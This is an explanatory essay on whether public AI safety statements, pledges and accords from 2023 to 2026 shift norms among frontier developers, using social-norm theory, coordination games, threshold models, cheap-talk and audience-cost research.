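# Whether official commitments and public endorsements change norms among AI developers and the public

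## Norms, endorsements and commitments, and what has been said officially about AI

Since 2023, presidents, governments, company executives and researchers have made many public statements about how companies should develop artificial intelligence. Some speakers asked for measures such as a pause in training or an international effort to control the pace of research, while others made promises about their own conduct, such as testing models before release. Hardly any of these statements have the force of law. If they change anything, it is because others, such as rival companies, employees, voters and legislators, hear them and act differently.

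The most important companies here are the frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models of their time. Between 2023 and 2026 these were chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Social scientists have studied how other people's opinions affect conduct since long before these companies existed, mostly in more ordinary settings. Their vocabulary is useful because people often use "changing norms" to mean several things that can change independently.

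### What a norm is

People use the word "norm" both for what most people do and for what they ought to do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines it more narrowly in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). For Bicchieri, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know it and have a conditional preference for following it. They prefer to follow it only if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people will prefer to follow it only if they also believe that those others may reward or punish them. Brushing one's teeth is not a social norm in this sense, because people do it whatever they think their neighbours do.

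Following a norm often means giving something up, and Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how people come to do it anyway. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Someone who cares only about the payoff always defects, because defecting gets 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating a cooperator third and being cheated last. Two such players each do best by matching the other's choice, so the game now has two stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

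In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, guessed that the leading laboratories would themselves like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to keep training larger models. It argued that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. This works if the laboratories are norm followers, which prefer to pause as long as the others do. A company that would most like to be the only one still training gains from its rivals' pause and has no reason to join it, even if it is sure they will keep their word. Much of the disagreement about public statements is about which kind of company the developers are, and nobody can tell that from the statements themselves.

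A threshold is the number of others who must act before a given person or company will act too. Thresholds vary, and each person's decision depends on whether they believe theirs has been reached. With only five or six frontier developers, one holdout could plausibly keep several others from reaching their thresholds. The definition also allows a norm to exist while nobody follows it, because many people may be ready to comply but waiting for evidence that the rest will.

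Bicchieri points out that when nobody can observe compliance, people who conform only for fear of sanctions may support a norm in public and break it in private. Outsiders can't see much of what AI developers promise to do, such as how they test a model or guard it against theft.

### Attitudes, perceived norms and behaviour

In the early 1970s, interviewers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent an apartment to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but Bicchieri recounts that they guessed only half of other landlords would. Their personal attitude (what a person approves of, whatever others think) differed from their perceived norm (what a person believes others do or approve of), and the perceived norm was wrong. Psychologists call a shared mistake of this kind pluralistic ignorance.

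Attitude, perceived norm and behaviour can each change without the others. Suppose a landlord disapproves of unmarried couples, believes the other landlords in town do too, and refuses to rent to them. If his niece moves in with her boyfriend, his attitude may soften, but he may still turn couples away because he thinks the other landlords would look down on him. If he instead reads about a survey showing that the others would all rent to such a couple, his perception of the norm changes, but he may still disapprove and, if he doesn't mind standing out, keep refusing. Or if the apartment stands empty for three months, he may rent it to the first couple who can pay without changing his opinion of unmarried couples or his beliefs about the other landlords.

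A person's behaviour often seems easier to predict from their beliefs about other people than from their own attitudes. *Social Norms* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the evidence that people act on their own attitudes as mixed. It cites 1969 work by Warner and DeFleur, who found that discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people thought society expected of them rather than what they thought was right. So a poll showing that voters had become more supportive of AI safety after a president's speech wouldn't establish that a norm had changed. Neither would a company's new safety document, since the company might have had commercial reasons to publish it.

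Norms can change quickly, as they did with smoking in public without asking permission. But the same encyclopedia entry reports the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's argument that there is no simple way to change a norm on purpose, whereas a legislature can change a law by passing a new one.

### Endorsements, commitments and the people who make them

An endorsement is a public statement that a practice or policy is right, with no promise by the speaker to do anything. A commitment is a public promise by a government or company about its own future conduct. Observers can check whether a commitment was kept and accuse the speaker of breaking it, and there may be legal consequences. Seven companies made commitments at the White House in July 2023. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine observed in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the announcement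 contained no means of enforcement. But the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can treat a company's failure to keep its public promises as a deceptive practice, and the firm warned that breaking these commitments might count as one.

A single document can be both a commitment and an endorsement. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the accord, "super intelligence" means AI in general, not AI that surpasses humans (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies committed to internal controls and outside audits. Trump endorsed the accord, telling reporters that it was morally binding. It created no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

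Speakers can also commit themselves to what they already do. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the six companies had adopted several of the accord's practices before they signed it. Such a promise can't have caused the behaviour it describes, though it may make the behaviour harder to abandon.

Speakers differ in their power to act on what they say. A head of government can follow a statement with orders, contracts or a bill. Governments acting together, as they did at the summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, can show that rival states accept the same description of a problem. Any government can also decline to sign, as the United States and Britain did with the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025.

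In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without a full halt. As chief executive of Anthropic, he could commit the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside it with nearly the same access as its own staff. The rest of his plan required action by other companies and governments, which he could only urge to take part.

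Employees and scientists can commit only themselves, but they have expertise, and employees also have the advantage that their companies need them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The Oregon landlords had no common knowledge, which requires that everyone know a fact, know that the others know it, and so on.

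### The two open letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. According to Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*, the pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. The demand for a public pause fits Bicchieri's account well, since each laboratory would have needed to see the others stop.

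The letter had 1,125 signatures when Computing reported on it and eventually more than 30,000. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk, who by that July had announced his own AI company, xAI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The signatures are imperfect evidence of what people thought. According to the Future of Life Institute, its staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and others, and the remaining signatories first saw it when they were invited to sign. Not all of them agreed with every part of it. The letter also leaked early, and some people maliciously added false names before the institute improved its checks.

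Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the wording: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the company heads Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Amodei signed. Other signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Martin Hellman, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science; Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI; and executives from Microsoft and Google. Meta's leaders did not sign. The center confirmed each signature by email or in person.

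The statement proposed no policy and required no action from its signatories, which probably helps explain why it attracted people who had not signed the pause letter. It made their shared concern public but didn't specify what any of them would do about it.

### The main statements from 2023 to 2026

Companies made promises about their own conduct on four of the nine occasions in the table, and a government had convened them on three of those four. More companies could join afterwards. The UK government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in May of that year and was still adding organisations to the list of signatories in February 2025.

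| Date | Statement | Who spoke | What they asked for or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | The Future of Life Institute, researchers and executives | Asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| 30 May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | Scientists and the heads of three frontier developers | Called for the world to give the risk priority; promised nothing |
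| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Promised eight measures for future models, including internal and external testing, security and public reporting |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | Recognised that the most capable AI could do catastrophic harm; promised to cooperate on identifying the risks |
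| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first | Promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries, without the United States and Britain | Endorsed inclusive, ethical and safe AI; set no binding duties |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies | Asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing |
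| September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Amodei, for Anthropic | Promised to admit embedded evaluators; asked companies and governments to coordinate |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee |

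### Three views of what such statements do

One view is that public statements change norms by showing people what others accept, so that those who were already willing to act learn that others are too, and begin to do so. Another is that a statement matters only when whoever made it would lose something by breaking it. That loss may be an audience cost, which is what a leader or company loses with voters, staff, customers or partners by going back on a public promise. A statement that can be made and broken without any loss is cheap talk. A third view is that pledges and endorsements can make binding policy harder to pass, because legislators and the public come to feel that someone is already dealing with the problem.

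Statements made on the day the White House Accord was signed support more than one of these views. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the companies that made the 2023 White House commitments had agreed to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. People who hope for a law can see that agreement as an interim step towards one, while others can see it as a reason not to hurry to pass one.

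The views differ on four questions. The first is whether public opinion changes after a leader speaks, and if so, whether people change their own attitudes or their idea of what everyone else thinks. The second is whether AI companies kept their promises, and whether they were more likely to keep those that would have been embarrassing or expensive to break. The third is whether a commitment by one developer or state spreads to others, in line with the idea of thresholds, or just lets rivals pull ahead. The fourth is whether endorsements have helped AI laws pass against opposition or have given opponents an argument that no law is necessary.

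## The view that public statements change norms by showing what others accept

The Oregon landlords misjudged what other landlords would accept, and proponents of this view think such mistakes are common. A practice that few people like can last for years because each person assumes the others approve and keeps quiet. Publicly telling them what others accept can then change their behaviour without changing their values or threatening them.

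### Why norms can give way quickly

In *Social Norms and Social Roles*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1996) says that norms work like taxes and subsidies, because people who break a norm feel shame and those who follow it gain approval. He describes an experiment in which the psychologist Robert Cialdini put flyers under the windscreen wipers of parked cars. On the way back to their cars, some drivers saw a passer-by, who was working for Cialdini, pick up a fast-food bag from the street and put it in a bin. Almost none of these drivers threw the flyer on the ground, compared with more than a third of those who hadn't seen anyone pick up litter. Sunstein doesn't think it helps much to say that the two groups had different preferences about litter.

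Because people want to avoid disapproval, what they say and do in public can differ greatly from what they would choose without it. Sunstein concludes that "social states are often more fragile than might be supposed". Someone who sets out to change a norm, whom Sunstein calls a norm entrepreneur, makes dissent a little easier by dissenting first. More people then dissent, which makes it easier still, until those who keep to the old norm are the ones who meet disapproval. Sunstein calls such a rapid shift a norm cascade, and gives the attack on apartheid and the fall of Communism as examples. Cooter (1998), in *Expressive Law and Economics*, similarly claims that a law can tip a set of norms into a new stable state without changing anyone's values.

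These fragile norms are much easier to spot after they have collapsed. Before then, people who privately reject a norm hide their objections, so an observer can't easily tell a practice that most people resent from one they are happy with.

### Why everyone has to know that everyone knows

People who privately want a change may still need a public statement to bring it about, because each may be unwilling to act without knowing that the others will. The political scientist Michael Chwe illustrates this in *Rational Ritual* (2001) with two co-workers separated by the crowd on a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to both of them to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other does. If one of them can't tell whether the other heard the shout, she stays on the bus. Even if she saw him look up, she may stay on because she doesn't know whether he knows that she heard.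 So both may go home even though both heard the invitation and wanted to accept it.

The co-workers lack common knowledge, which a public statement can create. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one of them says so openly, they all learn that the others know too.

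Chwe thinks that ceremonies, rallies and broadcasts get much of their power from letting the members of an audience know what the rest of the audience has seen. Advertisers seem to pay for this too. Most of the advertisements Chwe examined from the Super Bowl, the American football final, were for products that people want more if others want them too. Companies that sold such products were also willing to pay more per viewer to advertise on popular programmes.

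Experiments support the idea. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* reports one in which participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner made the same choice. More of them tried to work together when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger told them both or when each found out separately.

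There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. Eric Arias worked with UNESCO's Mexico office to test an audio soap opera against domestic violence in a village in Oaxaca. Chwe (2015), in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, reports that it had no significant effect on the attitudes of people who listened to it at home on a CD player, but did have an effect when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. This was only one village, and people who listen together can also discuss what they heard, which might change their minds in other ways.

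Chwe's article also describes the end of footbinding in China, drawing on work by the political scientist Gerry Mackie. Families bound their daughters' feet because they expected that no one would marry a daughter whose feet were unbound. Members of anti-footbinding societies publicly pledged to leave their daughters' feet unbound and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom had lasted more than 1,000 years but ended within a generation. Besides informing people, the pledges about sons provided husbands for the daughters, so parents who stopped binding had less to lose.

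### What a government's words can add

In most of these cases, almost anyone could have made the announcement. The law professor Richard McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, asks what is special about an announcement by a government. He imagines a country with no convention about which side of the road to drive on. The state proclaims that drivers should keep left, but everybody knows that it never enforces its proclamations. Drivers will probably keep left anyway, because nobody wants a head-on collision and the proclamation leads each driver to expect the others on the left. The proclamation has created a focal point, an option that stands out so much that people expect one another to choose it.

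McAdams cites two experiments in which players tried to coordinate on one of three options. When the experimenters suggested one of them, coordination rose from 40% to 98%. In groups of four, it rose from 17.8% to 78.9% when one randomly chosen player could first signal a choice to the others. McAdams acknowledges that neither experiment was about law, so they support his theory only indirectly.

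In his account, governments have two main advantages as speakers. Their statements get publicity, because newspapers cover new laws and people have a reason to find out about rules that might carry penalties. Their messages are also unlike everyone else's. Suppose a population needs a standard system of measurement, and many people have already recommended each of three candidates. One more recommendation will change nothing, because nobody can tell which system is ahead. A message that stands out can lead people to choose the same system, even if nobody considers the speaker wiser or more legitimate than the others. Another open letter about AI may be just one more recommendation. A president's endorsement is harder to miss, though it will stand out less if other officials contradict it.

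People who have to coordinate often disagree about how to do it. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, studied a game in which each player does best by being aggressive while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. A message that picked out one player as the winner tended to produce that result, even when the players knew that a mechanical device had chosen the message at random. Messages from a human speaker were significantly more effective than random ones only when the experimenters had chosen the speaker on merit.

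McAdams has also proposed a mechanism closer to the case of the landlords, in which people learn from legislation and court rulings what the public approves of. Their loyalties may affect whom they count as "the public". Nadler (2017) argues in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups* that people usually respond to law as members of groups, and that their groups' commitments shape their reactions. If that is right, a president's endorsement of AI safety could persuade supporters that people like them accept it, but have little effect on opponents or even put them off.

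### Two developers deciding whether to pace

A simple game shows when a public statement could be enough to make AI developers slow down. Two developers each choose whether to pace or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one developer's payoffs in each version of the game. The versions differ only in what that developer gets by racing while its rival paces.

| Developer's choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
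|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 3 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a large animal only if they work together. Let *p* be the probability the developer assigns to its rival pacing. Pacing is then worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so the developer does better by pacing if *p* is above 0.75.

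Suppose the developer puts *p* at 0.6. It expects 2.4 from pacing, so it races. If a public statement raises its estimate to 0.8, it expects 3.2 and paces, although its preferences haven't changed. If the rival hears the same statement and reasons the same way, both pace, which makes the statement true, and both get 4.

A rise in *p* from 0.3 to 0.5 would be just as large but would change nothing. So a statement may have no visible effect even if people believed it. A speech about winning the AI race could also lower *p* from 0.8 to 0.6 and start a race that neither developer wanted.

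As with the co-workers on the bus, it also matters that both developers hear the statement. If an official privately tells one developer that its rival would like to pace, that developer may believe this and still race, because the rival hasn't received any such assurance and will probably race to be safe.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races while its rival paces gets 5, perhaps because it wins the rival's customers. If the rival paces with probability *p*, racing is now worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*, while pacing is still worth 4*p*. Pacing would be better only if *p* were more than 1.5, which is impossible. Even a developer that is certain its rival will pace gets 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing. Both therefore race and get 3 each, although they would get 4 each if both paced. McAdams draws the same distinction: "Solving cooperation problems requires a change in payoffs",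 while coordination problems require only the right expectations.

The two versions also differ in how credible a promise is. In the stag hunt, a developer that intends to race gets 3 whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by pretending it will pace. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gains 2 if the pretence works. A promise to pace, with no penalty for breaking it, is therefore fairly good evidence of a developer's intentions in the stag hunt but almost no evidence in the prisoner's dilemma.

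Developers may have different payoffs. A company with a comfortable lead might be content to hold back if the others did, while one that is behind might see their restraint as a chance to catch up. If the leader knows this, it will expect that company to race and will race too. So a statement that works by changing expectations can fail if even one company would race regardless of what it expects the others to do.

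### Ten developers with different thresholds

With more than two developers, the order in which they act matters. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), illustrates this with an imaginary crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 have joined. Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, and nobody joins the person who breaks the window.

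The same thing can happen with ten developers deciding whether to adopt a safety practice, such as letting outsiders test their models before release. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, one adopts by itself, another follows, and eventually all ten adopt. But if the second developer's threshold is 2 instead of 1, adoption stops after the first developer, because all the others are waiting for at least two adopters.

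Granovetter expresses this as an equation. If *r*(*t*) is the share of the group that has joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than *x*, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]. Joining stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Among the ten developers with the gap in their thresholds, adoption stops at one in ten because only the developer that has already adopted has a threshold that low.

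A public statement can close the gap by reassuring the second developer enough to lower its threshold from 2 back to 1. Adoption then spreads to all ten, even though the other nine thresholds are unchanged. A government could also restart the spread by persuading any one additional company to adopt. Even the most reluctant company would do, because two adopters are enough to bring in both developers with a threshold of 2, and the rest follow.

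Granovetter mainly warns against guessing what people want from what the group does. He imagines newspapers describing his first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same. Similarly, if only one AI developer has adopted a practice, the others may be opposed to it or nearly ready to adopt it. Anyone who wants the practice to spread would need to respond very differently in each case.

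This model may make the process look more fragile than it is. In a 1996 working paper, Chwe studied people who tell one another their thresholds through a social network, and concluded that classic bandwagon models "overstate the fragility of collective action". In the example of the ten developers, when adoption has stopped at one, two developers are each waiting for two others to adopt. If they can talk, and each learns that the other is ready, they can adopt together without lowering their thresholds, because each then has the first adopter and the other developer. A statement that brings willing companies together in public might have the same effect.

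### How norms have spread among states

Norms among states have spread in a similar way. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the life of an international norm into three stages. In the first, advocates called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to adopt the norm, usually with the help of an organisation. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, for example, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and promoted the rule that armies should treat medics and the wounded as neutral. If enough states accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and the second stage begins, a cascade in which other states adopt it much faster. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it.

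Women's suffrage is the clearest of their examples. Twenty states had given women the vote by 1930, 82 years after campaigners met at Seneca Falls in New York. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, countries adopted women's suffrage only under strong pressure from a domestic movement, but afterwards countries did so without any. Support for a ban on land mines spread much faster. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban, and 124 had joined the treaty by December. In both cases, the cascade began when about a third of the world's states had accepted the norm.

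Finnemore and Sikkink suggest three reasons for states to join a cascade: they want others to see them as legitimate, they want to fit in, and their leaders want to be well thought of and to think well of themselves. None of these requires a state to expect a direct benefit from the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink also point out that norms prompt people to justify themselves. The United States never joined the land mine treaty, but it felt obliged to explain why it still used mines in South Korea. By the same reasoning, if AI companies began to explain at length why they weren't pacing, that would suggest a norm was forming, even before any of them slowed down.

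Finnemore and Sikkink's figure of one third comes from norms that did spread. They say that many norms never reach a tipping point, and that scholars have no theory of why tipping happens when it does. The figure also doesn't show that two of the five or six frontier AI developers would be enough. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it, as with countries that manufacture land mines. The land mine ban spread without the United States, and every other country that gave up its mines still made some places safer. But every frontier developer is probably critical to pacing, because if four companies pace and one doesn't, the remaining one may build the dangerous system first.

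### An experiment on mistaken beliefs in Saudi Arabia

The strongest evidence that correcting a perceived norm can change behaviour comes from *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), a field experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott. By custom, Saudi husbands had a large say in whether their wives worked. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and gathered them in groups of about 30, in which many of the men knew each other. The men answered anonymously whether they thought women should be able to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the room had said yes. Although 87% had said yes, about three quarters of the men guessed too low.

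The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. They then let every man choose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Of the men who had been told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who hadn't.

Three to five months later, the researchers asked what the wives had done. In the group that had received the correction, 16% had applied for a job outside the home and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 6% and 1% in the group that hadn't. The difference in how many had such a job was small and not statistically significant, which isn't very surprising after a few months, since getting a job also depends on employers.

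This experiment is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison because the men who learned what the others thought were chosen at random. It also measured what the men did, not just what they thought. But most of them already wanted the change, and none stood to gain by holding out while his neighbours' wives went to work, so their situation was more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. That may not be true of AI developers. The researchers also told the men about the views of others in the same room, which they had just collected. A president who announces what AI companies or voters accept may be wrong, or may seem to be saying it for political advantage.

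### The employees' statement and the "race to the top"

The closest thing to such a correction in AI is *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026. Schulman signed it to help create common knowledge. He also wrote that he would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. The statement seems well suited to creating common knowledge because its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. Senior people at each company can see that their counterparts elsewhere have accepted the same text, and know that those counterparts can see their names too.

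The shared knowledge this creates is fairly modest. The signatories didn't say that their companies would pace if they had the tools for it, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". One would expect that unwillingness in either version of the two-developer game, since a developer that paces alone gets a payoff of 0 in both. Finding out which version the companies are in would require knowing what each would do if it were sure that the others had slowed down.

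Anthropic has long relied on a different way of spreading norms, which it calls a "race to the top". Amodei describes this as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and making safety "something on which AI companies compete". This is partly an argument about beliefs, because if rivals think caution would ruin them, a cautious company that makes money is evidence that they are wrong. But companies will compete on safety only if someone rewards the safer ones, such as customers who prefer their products or researchers who would rather work there. Those rewards give a company more reason to be careful, so it may become more careful even if it expects its rivals to be reckless.

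By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought this was enough. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress so much that companies also had to limit their pace. He also called on governments to require other frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to do, rather than counting on those companies to follow Anthropic's example.

Amodei calls the evaluators the key step in making any commitment about pace verifiable. In the stag hunt, a credible report from evaluators inside a rival could raise a developer's estimate of *p* more than the rival's own promise would. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same report would only confirm that the rival could be overtaken, unless racing ahead of it carried some penalty.

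## The view that commitments matter only when breaking them is costly

Sceptics about public promises start from the case where nobody can tell whether a company kept its promise and nothing happens if it didn't. Companies lose nothing by making such a promise, so they will make it whether or not they plan to keep it. Suppose half the developers in an industry would keep a promise to slow down. If every developer makes that promise, someone who hears it from one of them should still put the chance that it will slow down at one half.

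### What cheap talk can and can't convey

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think that cheap talk sometimes matters. In one of their examples, a company can give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she will tell the truth and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim to be able, and the company will learn nothing from her claim.

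Most cases lie between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models communication between an informed speaker and a listener who want somewhat different things. For example, a developer might know how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator thinks every value equally likely. The regulator wants to set precautions at the same level as the danger, and the developer wants them 0.1 lower. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would understate the danger by 0.1. The regulator would learn to add 0.1 back, the developer would understate the danger by more, and the figures would soon be uninformative.

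A vaguer statement can still be credible. Suppose the developer reports only whether the danger is above or below 0.7, and the regulator sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". A developer whose model is at 0.75 would like precautions of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it truthfully reports "above". But if the developer wanted precautions 0.25 lower than the regulator did, no dividing line would make its report credible, and the regulator would learn nothing. In general, Crawford and Sobel found, talk is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

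Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for promises. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once others believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. A promise to pace fails both tests in a prisoner's dilemma. It passes both in the stag hunt between two developers, but only because a developer that races gets a payoff of 3 whatever its rival does.

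Suppose racing is worth 3.5 if the rival paces, because the developer gains a few of the rival's customers. The developer would still rather pace alongside its rival and get 4, so the promise is self-committing. But now a developer that has decided to race also wants its rival to pace, and will make the same promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that nobody should believe such a promise. Farrell and Rabin find his argument strong but suspect that talking would still help a good deal. If Aumann is right, developers could fail to reassure one another even when they would all prefer to slow down together.

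### Costly signals and audience costs

A promise is evidence of sincerity if only those who mean it are willing to pay for it. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 8 to a company that intends to be cautious, but only 3 to one that doesn't, whose reputation won't last. If the promise is free, both companies make it. If they must first spend 5, perhaps on a laboratory for testing dangerous models, only the cautious company makes the promise, which is then a costly signal of its intentions.

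The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a government can signal its intentions, sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it spends money up front, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it makes a public statement that will embarrass it if it later backs down. An AI company that builds a laboratory has sunk a cost. A chief executive who promises on television to test every model has tied the company's hands, provided that somebody will mind if it stops testing.

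Fearon (1994) introduced the idea of audience costs in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. In his model, two leaders in a crisis can attack, back down or escalate at any moment, and the audience costs of backing down grow as the public confrontation continues. This gives a leader who is bluffing a reason to give up early, so the adversary learns something when a leader doesn't. Fearon argued that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly because their leaders answer to stronger domestic audiences. In *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, Potter and Baum (2010) add that this requires a free press, since the public can't punish a failure it never hears about.

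*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that audience costs exist, using experiments within opinion surveys. In the basic experiment, more than 1,000 American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the US president stayed out of it, and others read that the president threatened to push the invaders out by force and then did nothing. The outcome was the same in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Audience costs also grew as the president escalated further before backing down.

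Politicians seem to take such signals into account too. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran an experiment with members of Israel's parliament and found that both tying hands and sinking costs made a leader look more resolved. The size of the effect depended on the member's views on foreign policy.

These experiments drew people's attention to a leader's signals in an invented crisis. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to avoid being accused of breaking them. The public also cared more about the policy than about whether the leader had been consistent, and they found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs may be larger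 than the historical record suggests, because leaders who expect to be punished heavily for an empty threat will avoid making one. Even so, a president who drops a promise about AI safety probably has little to fear from voters who never wanted it.

### When it pays to keep a promise

Suppose a company gains *G* by breaking its promise, has a chance *p* of being caught, and loses *C* if it is caught. On the sceptics' argument, a company that cares only about these gains and losses keeps its promise if *G* < *p* × *C*.

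Suppose a developer would gain 10 by skipping the safety tests it has promised, and would lose 40 if the public found out. With a 10% chance of detection, it expects to lose 4, so it skips the tests. It would run them if the chance of detection were above 25%, or if the chance stayed at 10% but the loss were more than 100.

The gain from breaking a commitment can also change. If a rival is about to release a better model and skipping the tests is now worth 30, the developer will skip them even with a 50% chance of detection. So a company may keep a promise for years while it has little to gain from breaking it, then break it the first time the gain is large, and outsiders will have had little warning from its good record.

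A penalty for breaking a promise can be useful even if it is too small to guarantee that the promise is kept. Suppose the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma have both promised to pace, and each expects to lose 2 if it breaks that promise. Racing is now worth 3 instead of 5 if the rival paces and 1 instead of 3 if the rival races, while pacing is still worth 4 and 0, respectively. This is a stag hunt, in which a developer will pace if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. A public statement that changed the developers' expectations of each other could therefore change what they do, which it couldn't without the penalty. If the expected penalty were more than 3, each developer would pace regardless of what it expected its rival to do.

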